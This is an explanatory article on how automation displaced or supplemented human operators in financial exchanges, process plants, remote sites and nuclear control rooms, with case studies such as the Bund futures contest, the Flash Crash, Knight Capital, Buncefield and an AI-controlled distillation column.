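In surveys, many people express a similar reluctance to ride in aircraft and cars without a person at the controls. When the bank UBS surveyed about 8,000 people in 2017, 54% said they were unlikely to take a pilotless flight and 17% said they were likely to. The American Automobile Association reported in early 2025 that 61% of US drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle and 13% would trust one.

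In April 2025 Alphabet, Google's parent company, said that its robotaxi business, Waymo, was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week. That is compatible with the survey, because 13 percent of American drivers is about 30 million people, far more than a service in a few cities needs. Robotaxi passengers also choose to ride, so ridership is weak evidence of whether the frightened majority has changed its mind.

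Someone who worked on the thirtieth floor could distrust the automatic elevator and still ride it every morning because the alternative was thirty flights of stairs, just as a commuter might distrust a driverless metro train and still take it. Ridership can therefore overstate trust when people have little choice. Surveys can overstate resistance, because respondents are judging an imagined trip with no fare, no destination and no previous safe rides to go by. Pilotless airliners have no regular passengers whose behaviour could show whether people would accept them. Nervous travellers can also choose a flight with pilots, so the first airline to remove them could lose customers to its competitors even if most people would eventually have got used to the change.

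## How speed and competition displaced floor traders

In the 1990s, customers of financial exchanges could choose between trading floors and electronic exchanges. At the start of 1997, the London International Financial Futures and Options Exchange (LIFFE), where traders shouted orders across a floor, handled about 65% of trading in German government bond futures. Over the next 21 months, it lost all of that business to an electronic exchange in Frankfurt.

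Floor traders connected buyers and sellers themselves, much as telephone operators connected calls at a manual switchboard, rather than running a machine as elevator attendants did. Computers could do this work years before most floors closed. LIFFE had its own automated system from 1989 but used it only after the floor had shut for the day.

### One order in three kinds of market

A future is a contract to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. To buy 100 futures on the Bund, the ten-year German government bond, a pension fund using LIFFE phoned a broker, who passed the order to a clerk at the edge of the floor. The clerk relayed it, often by hand signal, to a floor broker in the pit, the area set aside for that contract. The floor broker called out a bid and a trader who wanted to sell shouted back, a method called open outcry. Both wrote down the trade, and clerks later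 checked that the two records agreed.

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) assigned each stock to a specialist, a dealer who ran a continuous auction in it. From 1976 customers could send small orders to the specialist by computer. Hendershott and Moulton (2007), in *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market*, explain that he then had to execute each trade by hand. He could match the order with another customer's, let a floor broker standing nearby offer a better price, or trade for his own account.

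In an electronic order book, a computer stores the unfilled orders and ranks them by price, then usually by time of arrival. Say the cheapest offers are 300 shares at $20.01 and 500 at $20.02. A customer who will pay up to $20.02 a share for 600 shares gets 300 at each price, and the computer confirms both trades at once.

The electronic market needed fewer people. *How and When Do Markets Tip?* (Cantillon and Yin, 2007) points out that one broker could talk to the customer and enter the order, whereas open outcry also needed a floor broker. *Bund for Glory, or It's a Long Way to Tip a Market* (Pirrong, 2005) cites a Price Waterhouse estimate that labour and equipment for each trade cost about three times as much on a floor as on a screen.

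But floor traders could see who they were dealing with. Anyone who offers to trade risks dealing with someone who knows more about where the price is going, which economists call adverse selection. On a floor, a trader who used better information to exploit colleagues had to trade with them again the next day, and they could give him worse prices or tell him less.

Battalio, Ellul and Jennings tested whether those relationships mattered by studying stocks that the NYSE moved to another part of the floor for reasons unrelated to how well they traded. The specialist moved with the stock, but most of the floor brokers did not. Trading costs rose around the move and took about three months to return to their earlier level, which suggests that familiarity between traders had been saving customers money.

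### The contest for the Bund

LIFFE launched its Bund future in 1988, and it soon became the exchange's largest contract. In 1990 a group of German banks set up Deutsche Terminbörse (DTB), an electronic exchange that later became Eurex. DTB began trading an almost identical contract that November. Its first days were disappointing because traders prefer a liquid market, where they can buy or sell a large amount without moving the price much, and the traders were already in London.

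The German banks kept DTB going. In 1991 the leading ones agreed to quote prices there continuously, and later to meet volume targets. DTB's share rose to about 30% and stayed there until 1996. It then installed terminals abroad, matched LIFFE's trading hours and started a price war. In January 1998 it abolished its entry and annual fees and capped each customer's total trading fees, so large customers paid nothing for additional contracts. LIFFE did not cut its standard fee until late March. By July DTB had more than 95% of the market.

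Pirrong examined whether customers left because the screen had become more liquid. The usual measure of liquidity is the spread, the gap between the prices at which a trader can buy and sell. LIFFE's spreads were slightly narrower than DTB's until May 1998, by which time LIFFE had already lost most of the business, so by this measure most customers left while LIFFE was still the more liquid market.

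He also estimated how far a trade pushed the price. In simplified form, his model is:

change in log price = λV + effect of news

On days when an exchange traded between 100,000 and 200,000 contracts, each contract bought raised the price, and each contract sold lowered it, by an average of 0.00004% on LIFFE's floor and 0.00014% on DTB's screens. A purchase of 100 contracts would therefore raise the price by about 0.004% on the floor and 0.014% on the screen, or DM 10 and DM 35 on a contract worth DM 250,000.

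LIFFE had no reliable record of the size of each trade, so Pirrong inferred the sizes statistically and applied the same method to DTB for comparison. The method tends to overstate price impact, so the difference between the exchanges is more reliable than the estimates in marks. That difference supports the idea that anonymity made adverse selection worse in screen trading.

The floor's advantage was too small to save it, because liquidity also depends on volume. Price impact fell a great deal as volume rose from 40,000 contracts a day to 120,000, but changed little between 120,000 and 200,000. Once DTB was busy enough, the remaining gap in liquidity was small and lower fees could outweigh it. In October 1997 a trade of 100 contracts was still about $4 per contract cheaper on LIFFE, but in January 1998, after the fee cut, DTB was about $0.50 cheaper for its largest customers. LIFFE lost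 about 1 percentage point of market share a month during 1997 and 8 points a month between January and July 1998.

Cantillon and Yin (2007) looked at which firms joined each exchange, rather than where each trade took place, and concluded that access was the main reason for DTB's success. A LIFFE member needed staff in London, while a DTB member could in principle trade from anywhere. From 1996, European rules let firms elsewhere in the European Union do so. Of 361 financial groups that belonged to neither exchange at the start of 1990, 285 joined DTB. At most 75 LIFFE members switched to DTB or added a second membership. About 50 of the 285 newcomers had joined when DTB was founded, before it offered a Bund future, but even without them, newcomers far outnumbered the firms that came from LIFFE.

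*Competition between Exchanges* (Cantillon and Yin, 2010), a later and still incomplete draft, no longer gave access rules the main role. Deregulation had only a marginal effect on membership. Between 83% and 90% of the extra profit from joining an exchange came from things other than the Bund, such as the exchange's other products, and DTB and LIFFE suited different firms. The draft still credited the German banks with DTB's early volume and newcomers with helping it grow. It also found that firms belonging to both exchanges had delayed LIFFE's defeat by a few years.

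Pirrong better explains why the collapse came in 1998, since the largest monthly shift, 17 percentage points, came in the month of the fee cut. Cantillon and Yin better explain how DTB reached the point where a fee cut could be decisive, though their data is limited because it counts a two-person trading firm as one member, the same as a large bank. In both accounts, human traders mattered less to the outcome than they would have in a simple contest between humans and computers, because customers were choosing between whole exchanges with different fees, owners and products.

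Running a cheaper exchange was also not enough by itself. When Eurex tried to take US Treasury futures from the Chicago Board of Trade a few years later, Chicago cut its fees before Eurex opened. Eurex also had no group of local banks committed to using it, and it won only a trivial share in its first months. LIFFE abandoned member ownership in 1999 and became fully electronic. Until then its members had included people who made their living on the floor, which may partly explain why it was slow to change.

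### How a rule on quotations changed the New York floor

The NYSE had much longer to adapt. Floor traders took part in about 70% of its volume in 1990–91, just over half at the start of 1999, and slightly above 20% by June 2006. The exchange introduced automatic execution in 2000, but only for orders of up to 1,099 shares and with limits on how often a customer could use it.

Regulation NMS, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2005, gave the NYSE a reason to remove those limits. Suppose the NYSE offered a stock at $20.00 and another exchange offered it at $20.01. An older rule for NYSE-listed stocks protected the $20.00 offer even if a specialist had to execute it by hand, so a buyer could not simply take the worse price elsewhere. Regulation NMS protected only quotations that a computer could execute immediately, so a buyer in a hurry could now pay $20.01 instead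 of waiting for the specialist.

The rule let exchanges keep their specialists, but an exchange that relied on them could lose orders even when it had the best price. Many customers also wanted faster trades. Someone buying one stock and selling another as a pair is exposed to price changes until both trades are complete, and a broker splitting a large order into many small ones loses time on each one.

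The NYSE responded with the Hybrid Market, which it phased in between October 2006 and January 2007. The new system made automatic execution the default and raised its limit to one million shares. Specialists could use their own algorithms to trade with incoming orders. They still ran the opening and closing auctions by hand, and they took over if a price moved too quickly. In *Automation, speed, and stock market quality*, Hendershott and Moulton (2011) report that the time to execute a market order, one with no price limit, fell from 10 seconds to less than one.

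For their 2007 draft, Hendershott and Moulton matched 500 NYSE stocks with 500 similar ones on Nasdaq, a rival exchange that was already electronic. The floor's share of trading in the NYSE stocks fell from 15% in the month before the change to 11% in the month after, and spreads widened relative to Nasdaq. In the published version, they attribute the wider spreads to more adverse selection, and also find that prices became less noisy and more efficient. They had reported more short-lived volatility in the draft, so the evidence is less settled on noise than on spreads.

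Automation sometimes made trading cheaper. In 2003 the NYSE replaced the specialist's manual updating of the best quotations with automatic updating, one stock at a time. Hendershott's *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* found that spreads on large stocks narrowed after the change. Customers paid somewhat more when computers later took over most of the trading as well.

Floor traders' share of NYSE volume was below 10% by mid-2007. Most of the decline came before the Hybrid Market, so Regulation NMS probably sped up the move away from manual trading rather than starting it. In September 2025 the SEC held a public discussion on whether to keep the rule's protection of quotations, but by then the NYSE had relied on automatic execution for more than 18 years.

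### What the remaining people add

The pandemic gave researchers a chance to see what the remaining floor traders were worth. The NYSE closed its floor on March 23, 2020, while electronic trading continued. Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, compared NYSE stocks with similar Nasdaq stocks before and after that date:

effect = (NYSE after − NYSE before) − (Nasdaq after − Nasdaq before)

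The subtraction matters because the whole market was in turmoil. In a hypothetical example, an index of pricing errors rises from 100 to 150 on the NYSE and from 100 to 146 on Nasdaq. The study would attribute 4 points of the NYSE increase to the closure and the other 46 to the general turmoil.

Spreads and pricing errors rose more in the stocks that had lost floor trading. *Not so fast, robots* (2023), a press release from Roesch's university, the University at Buffalo School of Management, puts the increase in pricing errors at 2% to 6%. The floor then reopened in two stages with different arrangements. Brogaard and his co-authors compared the two stages and concluded that people talking in person pass on useful information that algorithms lack. The finding is credible, but the effect is modest and may partly reflect the disruption of sending everyone home at a few days' notice, which a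 planned closure could have avoided.

Studies agree less about the end of the day, when the NYSE sets each stock's official closing price in an auction. Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?* quotes an earlier version of the Brogaard study, which found that closing the floor did the most harm around the opening and closing auctions. Hu and Murphy's *Vestigial Tails?* (2020) found that the closing auction generally improved while the floor was shut.

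Floor brokers have the unusual privilege in that auction of entering a type of order called the D-Order until ten seconds before 4:00 p.m., while ordinary closing orders have to arrive by 3:50, according to the NYSE. Before the pandemic, the exchange also left D-Orders out of its published forecasts of the closing price and volume until 3:55, so everyone else was committing to trades with less information than the brokers had.

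When the floor closed, D-Orders stopped. The share of the final volume matched by 3:55 rose from 56% to 84%, and the gap between the forecast price and the actual closing price shrank by about 31%. Both changes reversed when the floor reopened in May.

That result is partly mechanical, because a forecast is bound to be more accurate if nobody can add a large order after it. An accurate forecast of the closing price also doesn't prove that the price is right. Brogaard and his co-authors measured the quality of trading and prices, so both studies could be right about much of what they measured. But the published version of *Vestigial Tails?* has more direct evidence against the late orders. Price changes in the closing auction were more likely to reverse on the NYSE than on Nasdaq, a sign that temporary imbalances had pushed prices too far.

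Hu and Murphy estimate that the privilege also brought the exchange an additional $52 million to $101 million in D-Order fees in 2018. The work is becoming less manual. *NYSE Closing Auction* (Lichoulas, 2025) reports that since August 29, 2025, floor brokers have used only outside software to automate the entry of D-Orders. Some of the brokers' business therefore depends on a rule that reserves late access for them, whether or not they exercise any judgement over the order.

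The London Metal Exchange also kept a floor, known as the ring, for a narrower purpose. It shut the ring in March 2020 and proposed in January 2021 to make the closure permanent. After objections from dealers and from businesses that buy and sell physical metal, it reopened the ring that September. Dealers there went back to setting the midday official prices that many metal contracts use, but the exchange continued to set closing prices electronically.

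Metal futures suit floor trading better than Bund futures did, because a customer can choose delivery on any business day over the next three months. Customers often need to swap one date for another, and sixty possible dates make 1,770 pairs. Few of those pairs will have a buyer and a seller waiting on a screen at the same moment, but dealers in a ring can negotiate several dates at once. This is a reasonable argument for keeping people in one part of the market, although the dealers who made it also had a financial interest in keeping the floor.

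### When trading outran its supervisors

Once computers traded with each other, people could no longer intervene between trades. The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010 showed how little time they had.

| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A fund manager's program begins selling 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion, at a pace set by trading volume, whatever the price |
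| 2:41–2:45 | Buyers withdraw and the futures fall by more than 5% |
| 2:45:28 | The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers automatically pause trading in the futures for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the futures begin to recover, but many individual stocks keep falling |
| About 3:00 | Most stocks are back near their earlier prices |

Some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. The program's rule made matters worse because it sold faster as volume rose, and rapid trading between computers was raising the volume. Five seconds was enough time for buyers to return to the futures market, though too short for a committee to discuss anything.

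The NYSE designed its Hybrid Market to give people more time than that. When a stock moved too far too fast, the exchange switched from automatic execution to its slower auction, as it did for many stocks that afternoon. But other exchanges kept trading the same stocks, and Regulation NMS did not protect the NYSE's slow quotations. Orders could go elsewhere, so the NYSE could not slow the market as a whole.

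Two years later, trouble began inside a single firm, Knight Capital, one of the largest US stock traders. Knight installed new software on its order-routing servers but missed one of the eight. The old program on that server included a function that Knight no longer used, and the new orders reactivated it.

| August 1, 2012 | What happened |
|---|---|
| From about 8:00 a.m. | An internal system sends staff 97 emails that mention an error, but nobody acts on them |
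| 9:30 | The market opens, and the faulty server starts sending orders without registering that earlier ones have been filled |
| During the next 45 minutes | Staff remove the new software from the seven good servers, which makes those servers malfunction too |
| About 10:15 | Knight stops the orders after more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks |

Knight lost more than $460 million, about $10 million per minute of trading. Its staff were watching the system and had authority over it, but their first repair made the fault worse, much as the controllers of the Michigan pipeline pumped more oil into a broken pipe. They had to diagnose the problem while the losses mounted, whereas a device that blocked the orders would not have needed a diagnosis.

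### Circuit breakers, limits and kill switches

Exchanges and regulators responded by having machines, rather than people, intervene first. Market-wide circuit breakers, which suspend trading after a large fall, were introduced after the crash of October 1987. The market as a whole did not fall far enough to trigger them during the Flash Crash, so the SEC introduced a breaker for individual stocks, which paused trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. The pause applied on every exchange at once, so traders could not send their orders to a faster exchange instead.

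In 2013 a system of price bands began to replace that breaker. The bands follow a stock's average price over the previous five minutes, and for most of the day they allow large stocks to move 5% in either direction. Exchanges reject trades outside the bands. If the price stays at either limit for 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops for five minutes.

The other safeguards act on a firm's orders rather than on the market price. An SEC rule that took effect in 2011 requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange. A kill switch cancels a firm's open orders and blocks new ones.

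| Safeguard | What sets it off | Who or what can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide circuit breaker | The S&P 500 index falls 7%, 13% or 20% from the previous day's close | All US stock exchanges stop trading automatically |
| Price bands | A stock's price stays at the edge of its band | The stock's main exchange declares the pause, and the others follow |
| Pre-trade limit | An order is too large, badly priced or beyond the customer's credit | The broker's software rejects it, under limits that the broker controls |
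| Kill switch | A preset loss or volume, or a person's decision | The trading firm, and in many cases its broker or the exchange |

Since 2018, European Union rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch. They also require exchanges to be able to cancel a firm's orders at the firm's request or when the exchange or a regulator has suspended the firm. In the United States, the SEC can suspend trading in a stock for up to ten business days.

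People still choose a circuit breaker's thresholds, investigate what triggered it and decide which trades to cancel, but they no longer make the initial decision to halt trading. The circuit breaker does that automatically, much as an automatic trip in a chemical plant shuts down equipment without waiting for a person.

A market can stop much more easily than an aircraft, which is one reason exchanges could automate so fully. Halts still do some harm, because investors can't sell and traders who own related assets can't tell what those assets are worth. On August 24, 2015, price bands caused nearly 1,300 halts, many of them in funds that hold baskets of stocks. Some of those stocks were halted too, so traders had trouble pricing the funds. In March 2020, by contrast, the market-wide circuit breaker stopped trading for 15 minutes on each of four days, and trading resumed in an orderly way.

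A limit also works only if the firm connects it to the right system. The SEC's rule on pre-trade checks was already in force when Knight's software failed. Knight had set a limit for the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but had not linked it to the servers sending the orders. The SEC fined the firm $12 million in 2013.

Even a prompt kill switch would have left Knight with the shares it had already traded. By the time its orders stopped, it had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted stock and sold short about $3.15 billion of stock it didn't own. People then had to find a buyer, and Knight sold the positions to Goldman Sachs at a discount.

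## How process plants divide control between people and machines

Stock exchanges let machines respond first to trouble and left people to diagnose it. Refineries and chemical plants had long divided the work in a similar way. Automatic controls keep the plant within its normal limits, a separate protective system shuts it down when conditions become too dangerous, and operators handle most problems in between. A shutdown is more disruptive at a refinery than on an exchange, because a refinery can take days to restart and restarting is hazardous. Owners therefore have a strong reason to keep operators who can bring the plant back to normal before it shuts down.

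### Loops, targets and trips

The basic unit of process control is the feedback loop. A sensor measures something, such as the temperature at a furnace outlet, and a controller compares the reading with a target, the set point. The controller then moves a valve to shrink the gap. Most controllers use a formula with three terms, known as PID (proportional, integral, derivative) control:

valve movement = P × e + I × (sum of e over time) + D × (rate of change of e)

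A PID controller adjusts a valve using the gap between the set point and the reading, and engineers choose the settings P, I and D for each loop. Suppose a furnace's set point is 350°C, the reading is 346°C and P is 2% of the fuel valve's travel per degree. The proportional term (P) opens the valve by 8%. That alone would usually leave the furnace a little cool, because the extra fuel disappears as the gap closes. The integral term (I) keeps adding fuel for as long as any gap remains, and the derivative term (D) reduces the fuel when the temperature is rising fast.

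A large plant has hundreds of these loops. A network of computers called a distributed control system runs them and displays the readings in a control room. Operators there choose the set points, start and stop equipment, answer alarms and take over a loop by hand when its sensor reading looks wrong. Their colleagues outside take samples, inspect equipment and turn the valves that have no motor.

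The protective system has a narrower job. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, distinguishes automatic trips, which act when a reading passes a safe limit, from interlocks, which block a dangerous command whether it comes from an operator or the control system. Some trips only have to close a valve or cut the power. Others must inject a chemical to slow a reaction or supply emergency cooling, which requires utilities that might fail in the same accident.

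Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) wants automatic safety shutdowns, or trips, to be independent of the ordinary controls. In its guidance on IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants, IEC (2003) explains that if both systems share a valve and it sticks, the trip can't use it either.

### Why operators stayed after the loops closed

Before plants had digital computers, feedback controllers held temperatures and pressures at their set points. Early computers offered a better way to choose those set points. *Process Computer Control Concepts* (1959) describes one that read the instruments and gave the operator up-to-date figures for heat balance, catalyst consumption and yield. The operator then reset the controllers. Letting the computer reset them was called "closing the loop".

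In 1959, Texaco put a process at its refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, under closed-loop control by an RW-300 computer from Ramo-Wooldridge. A letter in *Your Letters*, from the magazine of the automation society ISA, gives the date as March 15 and calls the system the first closed loop in the petroleum and chemical industry. The letter says the computer controlled an isomerization unit, but the Computer History Museum's *Texaco refinery, Port Arthur, Texas* describes a polymerization process. According to the museum, the system made the process more efficient and reduced the cost of replacing catalyst. Texaco could get both benefits without removing the operator.

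The computer also could not run a plant alone, because it could optimise only what engineers could measure and model. In *How To Plan Computer Control*, Phister (1959) acknowledged limits in process theory, process data and instruments, even though he was director of engineering at the company that made the RW-300. Operators still handled start-ups, broken sensors and unfamiliar upsets.

Reliability was another concern. Stout and Williams (1995), in *Pioneering work in the field of computer process control*, note that engineers had worked out the ideas behind computer control by the early 1950s but had to wait for small, reliable machines. Some companies kept their older controls when they added a computer. In International Paper's mills, an IBM 1800 adjusted the set points of analog controllers, which worked the valves. An eyewitness in the Computer History Museum's *We’ve Heard of ROLMs;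 But What the Heck is a Dual-ROLM?* (2011) remembers being "a bit spooked" by knobs that turned by themselves. If the computer stopped, the controllers could keep working to their last set points, and the operators already had the knobs in front of them.

In the early 1960s engineers began using computers to control valves directly. They estimated that a plant with 200 loops would need about 150 readings a second. Individual controller devices had been doing that work, so the change removed hardware from the control room rather than operators.

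### How much credit a safety calculation gives the operator

Engineers estimate the risk of an accident with layers-of-protection analysis. They start with how often an upset occurs and multiply by the chance that each safeguard fails to stop it. Suppose a vessel's pressure control fails once in ten years. An alarm then sounds, and the operator fails to respond correctly one time in ten. If the operator fails, an automatic trip should shut the vessel down, but it fails one time in a hundred:

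0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 accidents a year, or one in 10,000 years

The operator's response is a credited human action, meaning that the safety case counts on a person to take it. Changing the safeguards shows how much it contributes:

| Safeguards | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|
| Operator and trip | 10,000 years |
| Trip only | 1,000 years |
| Operator only | 100 years |
| Two fully independent trips, no operator | 100,000 years |

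These are round numbers, but they agree with published guidance. Under IEC 61511, nobody may claim that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years (HSE's Health and Safety Laboratory, 2016), so one upset in ten years is close to the best permitted claim. HSE assumes that operators fail one time in ten in a well-designed system, and one in a hundred at best. IEC's example of a very simple trip, with one switch, a relay and one valve or similar device, fails 7.7 times in a thousand.

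Results that look precise still depend on rough inputs. A table from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers uses one failure in a hundred for relief valves, but the published figures it draws on range from one in ten to one in 100,000.

A plant can normally claim no more than a tenfold reduction in risk from an operator's response. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, which uses a later edition of the standard, allows a larger claim only if the alarm, the operator and the equipment together meet the requirements for a safety system. HSE also expects a separate alarm and a written response that is "simple, obvious and invariant". Plants can therefore claim the largest risk reduction from operators for tasks that need the least judgement, which are also the tasks a machine could most easily take over.

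The larger claim is also difficult to prove. Bridges (2017), a safety consultant, reports that validating human responses has been a "show stopper" for many companies. The number of drills required may explain why. To show with 95% confidence that operators fail no more than one time in ten, a company needs 29 successful drills in a row. To show that they fail no more than one time in a hundred, it needs 299. People who are expecting a drill may also do better than people on an ordinary night shift.

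This small credit understates what operators contribute. The Health and Safety Laboratory points out that the "basic process control system" includes operators' actions, so the first number already reflects everything they do to prevent upsets. If the same vessel had an upset every year without them, the trip alone would leave one accident in 100 years instead of one in 1,000. The laboratory also complained that IEC 61511 gives "little or no help" on including human factors in the calculation.

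Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the safeguards fail independently. IEC warns that two safety systems can share a design mistake, a programming error, corrosion or a lightning strike. Suppose that one upset in a hundred comes from a fault that disables both the alarm and the trip:

0.1 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0011 accidents a year, or one in about 900 years

That one unlisted fault makes the accident eleven times as likely. The simple calculation also leaves out a trip that a technician bypassed for a test and forgot to restore, an upset caused by the operator's own mistake, and a change to the plant that nobody assessed.

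### The alarm flood at Milford Haven

The explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on July 24, 1994, shows that the operator's one-in-ten figure may not hold in a real emergency. A lightning storm disturbed the plant that morning, and operators struggled to control it for about five hours. According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, so liquid kept flowing into a vessel it could not leave.

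The screens didn't show an overview of the process, which might have helped operators see that more was going in than coming out. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every two or three seconds. Engineers call this an alarm flood. One fault pushes many readings past their limits, and the alarms arrive faster than anyone can understand them.

The layers-of-protection calculation is based on one alarm and one response, so its figure for operator failure is far too low during an alarm flood. It can even encourage floods, because adding an alarm is a cheap way to claim a tenfold reduction in risk. HSE's guidance recommends grouping related alarms, showing which came first and hiding those from equipment that is out of service. These measures help, but they require designers to decide in advance what to hide from the operator.

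HSE also criticised the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. More training may not fix that, since keeping a unit running through a disturbance is a large part of an operator's job. An automatic trip on a high liquid level operates regardless of lost production or which valve is stuck. But Milford Haven is weak evidence against human supervision in general, because the operators had a false valve reading, poor displays and badly maintained equipment.

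### When the automatic layers fail together

Automatic protection failed at Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London, in December 2005. A diagram from the JRC, the European Commission's research service, shows the sequence. The float in a tank's gauge stuck, so the level on the control-room display stopped changing as petrol kept flowing in. The alarms used the same gauge, so they never sounded. A separate high-level switch should have been the last defence, but it was in the wrong position. The tank overflowed and the vapour exploded, setting fire to 20 tanks.

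The gauge had stuck so often that staff timed the filling of tanks with alarm clocks instead of repairing it. They also did not understand how the switch worked. A passing driver smelled petrol and pressed the fire alarm. The calculation would not have counted the driver as a layer of protection, but the driver detected what two instruments had missed.

UKOPA's *WG1 Proposals* (2025), a pipeline association's copy of the industry's response to the disaster, recommends that a depot receiving fuel have ultimate control of the filling and be able to stop or divert a delivery without relying on a distant company or a communications link.

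### Sites without resident operators

Unattended sites need the same division of control as staffed ones. People can decide remotely how much a site should produce, but the equipment that puts it into a safe state has to work locally, even if the communication link fails.

Oseberg H, a Norwegian oil platform that began production in 2018, has no living quarters or helicopter deck. Staff on another platform control it, and maintenance crews visit by ship once or twice a year. Such platforms suit remote control because they contain little more than wells, pipes and valves, while the complicated processing happens elsewhere. If pressure is lost, valves that need it to stay open can close by themselves and stop the flow from the wells. Removing the operators also leaves fewer people exposed to accidents, since offshore workers otherwise sleep beside the hazard and fly to it by helicopter. Accident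 losses can therefore fall, which makes that term negative in the cost formula for removal.

Hydroelectric stations have a similar advantage. Their controls can cut off the water, stop the turbine and disconnect the generator, while surplus water goes over a spillway. The station can usually restart within minutes, so an unnecessary shutdown does little harm. One control centre can therefore run many stations.

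Automatic control still depends on its instruments. Three days after a tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, pumps overfilled the upper reservoir of Taum Sauk, a remotely operated hydroelectric plant in Missouri. The level sensors had come loose and read too low, and the backup probes were too high to stop the pumps in time. Water poured over the embankment and broke through it, releasing more than a billion gallons. Someone beside the reservoir might have noticed, but the staff on site at Buncefield did not prevent the overflow there.

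Refineries are harder to leave unattended because their units feed each other. Stopping one can upset the next, and restarting them takes many manual steps. A company can move the control room farther away, but it still needs people near the equipment.

### Artificial intelligence on a distillation column

Artificial intelligence has recently taken over some of the adjustments that conventional controllers left to operators. In 2022 operators at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, were adjusting two valves on a butadiene purification tower about every 15 minutes. They had to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. Yokogawa, a maker of control systems, announced that it and the plant's owner, JSR, had used an AI system to control the process for 35 days in a row (Yokogawa 2022).

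The ENEOS system used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. It trained on a simulator that engineers had built from plant data. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes the next steps, based on a 2026 talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at the plant. For six months the AI only made recommendations, and operators entered the ones they accepted. It then controlled the valves directly, within fixed limits. During a 35-day run, from January 17 to February 21, 2022, nobody had to take over and the product stayed within specification.

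ENEOS Materials, formerly JSR's synthetic-rubber business, formally adopted the system after almost a year of testing (Yokogawa, 2023). Over that year, the system coped with seasonal temperature swings of about 40°C and used about 40% less steam than manual control. By 2026 it had been in use for more than four years, including regular shutdowns and maintenance, and Sakura attributed no problems to the model.

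These results come from the companies involved, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article. The 40% saving is relative to people adjusting valves by hand, so it doesn't show how the AI compares with another automatic controller. Sakura said the team chose this tower because conventional control had not fully solved the problem, and that the team did not want to replace controllers that already worked well.

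The alarms and interlocks stayed in place, and operators can switch the AI off. Keeping the AI out of the safety system also fits the caution in IEC 61511. For one middle grade of safety function, IEC (2003) let companies use certain programmable controllers based on their past record, but only if the controllers contained no artificial intelligence. A later edition replaced that text.

The companies report a lighter workload at Yokkaichi rather than fewer operators. But after four years, operators who switch the AI off may have had little recent practice balancing the tower by hand, which is the loss of skill Bainbridge described.

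## Why nuclear control rooms kept licensed operators

Chemical plant owners have considerable freedom to choose how many operators to employ, but American nuclear plant owners have much less because federal rules limit who may operate the controls and, at existing plants, set how many of those people must be on shift. Yet machines already handle the first response to most emergencies.

### What the crew does and what happens without it

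A US reactor usually runs at steady full power for 18 to 24 months between refuellings. The control-room crew watches the plant, tests standby equipment and makes small adjustments as the fuel burns up. It also decides whether faulty components still meet the limits in the plant's licence, and directs colleagues who work valves and breakers elsewhere on the site.

In an emergency, an automatic trip drops control rods into the core and stops the chain reaction within seconds. Emergency pumps start by themselves if the reactor loses cooling water, and diesel generators start if the plant loses outside power. The crew checks that these systems have worked, manually activates any that have not, and works through written procedures.

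Some accidents require more action from the crew. In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, hot water from the core flows through thousands of thin tubes in the steam generators and boils a separate supply of water. If a tube breaks, the crew has to work out which steam generator is leaking, isolate it and lower the reactor's pressure to stop the leak. Safety analyses for existing plants are based on the crew doing this, which makes it a "credited human action".

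Stopping the chain reaction does not put a reactor in a safe state, because the products of fission keep giving off heat. For a reactor that has run for T seconds, a standard approximation for this decay heat t seconds after shutdown is:

decay heat ÷ full power ≈ 0.066 × (t^−0.2 − (t + T)^−0.2)

A nuclear plant that generates 1,000 MW of electricity produces about 3,000 MW of heat. After a year at full power, its reactor still produces about 190 MW of heat one second after shutdown, 32 MW after an hour and 14 MW after a day. A large reactor needs cooling for days after it stops, so its pumps, valves and power supplies have to keep working.

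Nuclear control rooms kept licensed operators even though routine control could be automated. Digital computers have controlled CANDU plants, the heavy-water reactors that Canada developed, since Pickering opened near Toronto in 1971. Two computers each run the full set of control programs, and the second takes over if the first fails. They regulate the reactor's power, even it out across the core, and control the pressure and water level in the steam generators. Remotely controlled machines replace fuel while the reactor is running. Separate systems can shut the reactor down without the computers.

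Computers in CANDU reactors make continuous adjustments across a large core that a person would have struggled to make. This kind of control can clearly be automated, but Canada's regulator still certifies the control room operators, who diagnose leaks and decide whether to keep a damaged plant running.

### Who may touch the controls

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses both nuclear plants and their operators. Under Section 50.54 of its regulations, a plant's owner may let only licensed operators and supervised trainees manipulate the controls, meaning the mechanisms that directly affect the reactor's power or the speed of its chain reaction. The operator at the controls must know about and consent to the use of any other equipment that could affect the reactor's power. Senior operators direct the other operators' licensed work.

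The same section fixes the smallest crew allowed on site:

| State of a single-unit plant | Senior operators | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Running | 2 | 2 |
| Cold shutdown or refuelling | 1 | 1 |

While the reactor runs, one senior operator must be in the control room and another licensed person at the controls. Two running units that share a control room need five licensed people in total rather than eight.

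Under Part 55 of the regulations, a candidate for an individual licence must pass a written examination and an operating test for a particular plant. Licence holders must then complete regular requalification training and have a medical examination every two years (CustomsMobile, 2025). Those who haven't worked enough shifts in a quarter must complete at least 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before resuming their licensed duties (eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations). These rules set a legal minimum for the kind of practice Bainbridge recommended.

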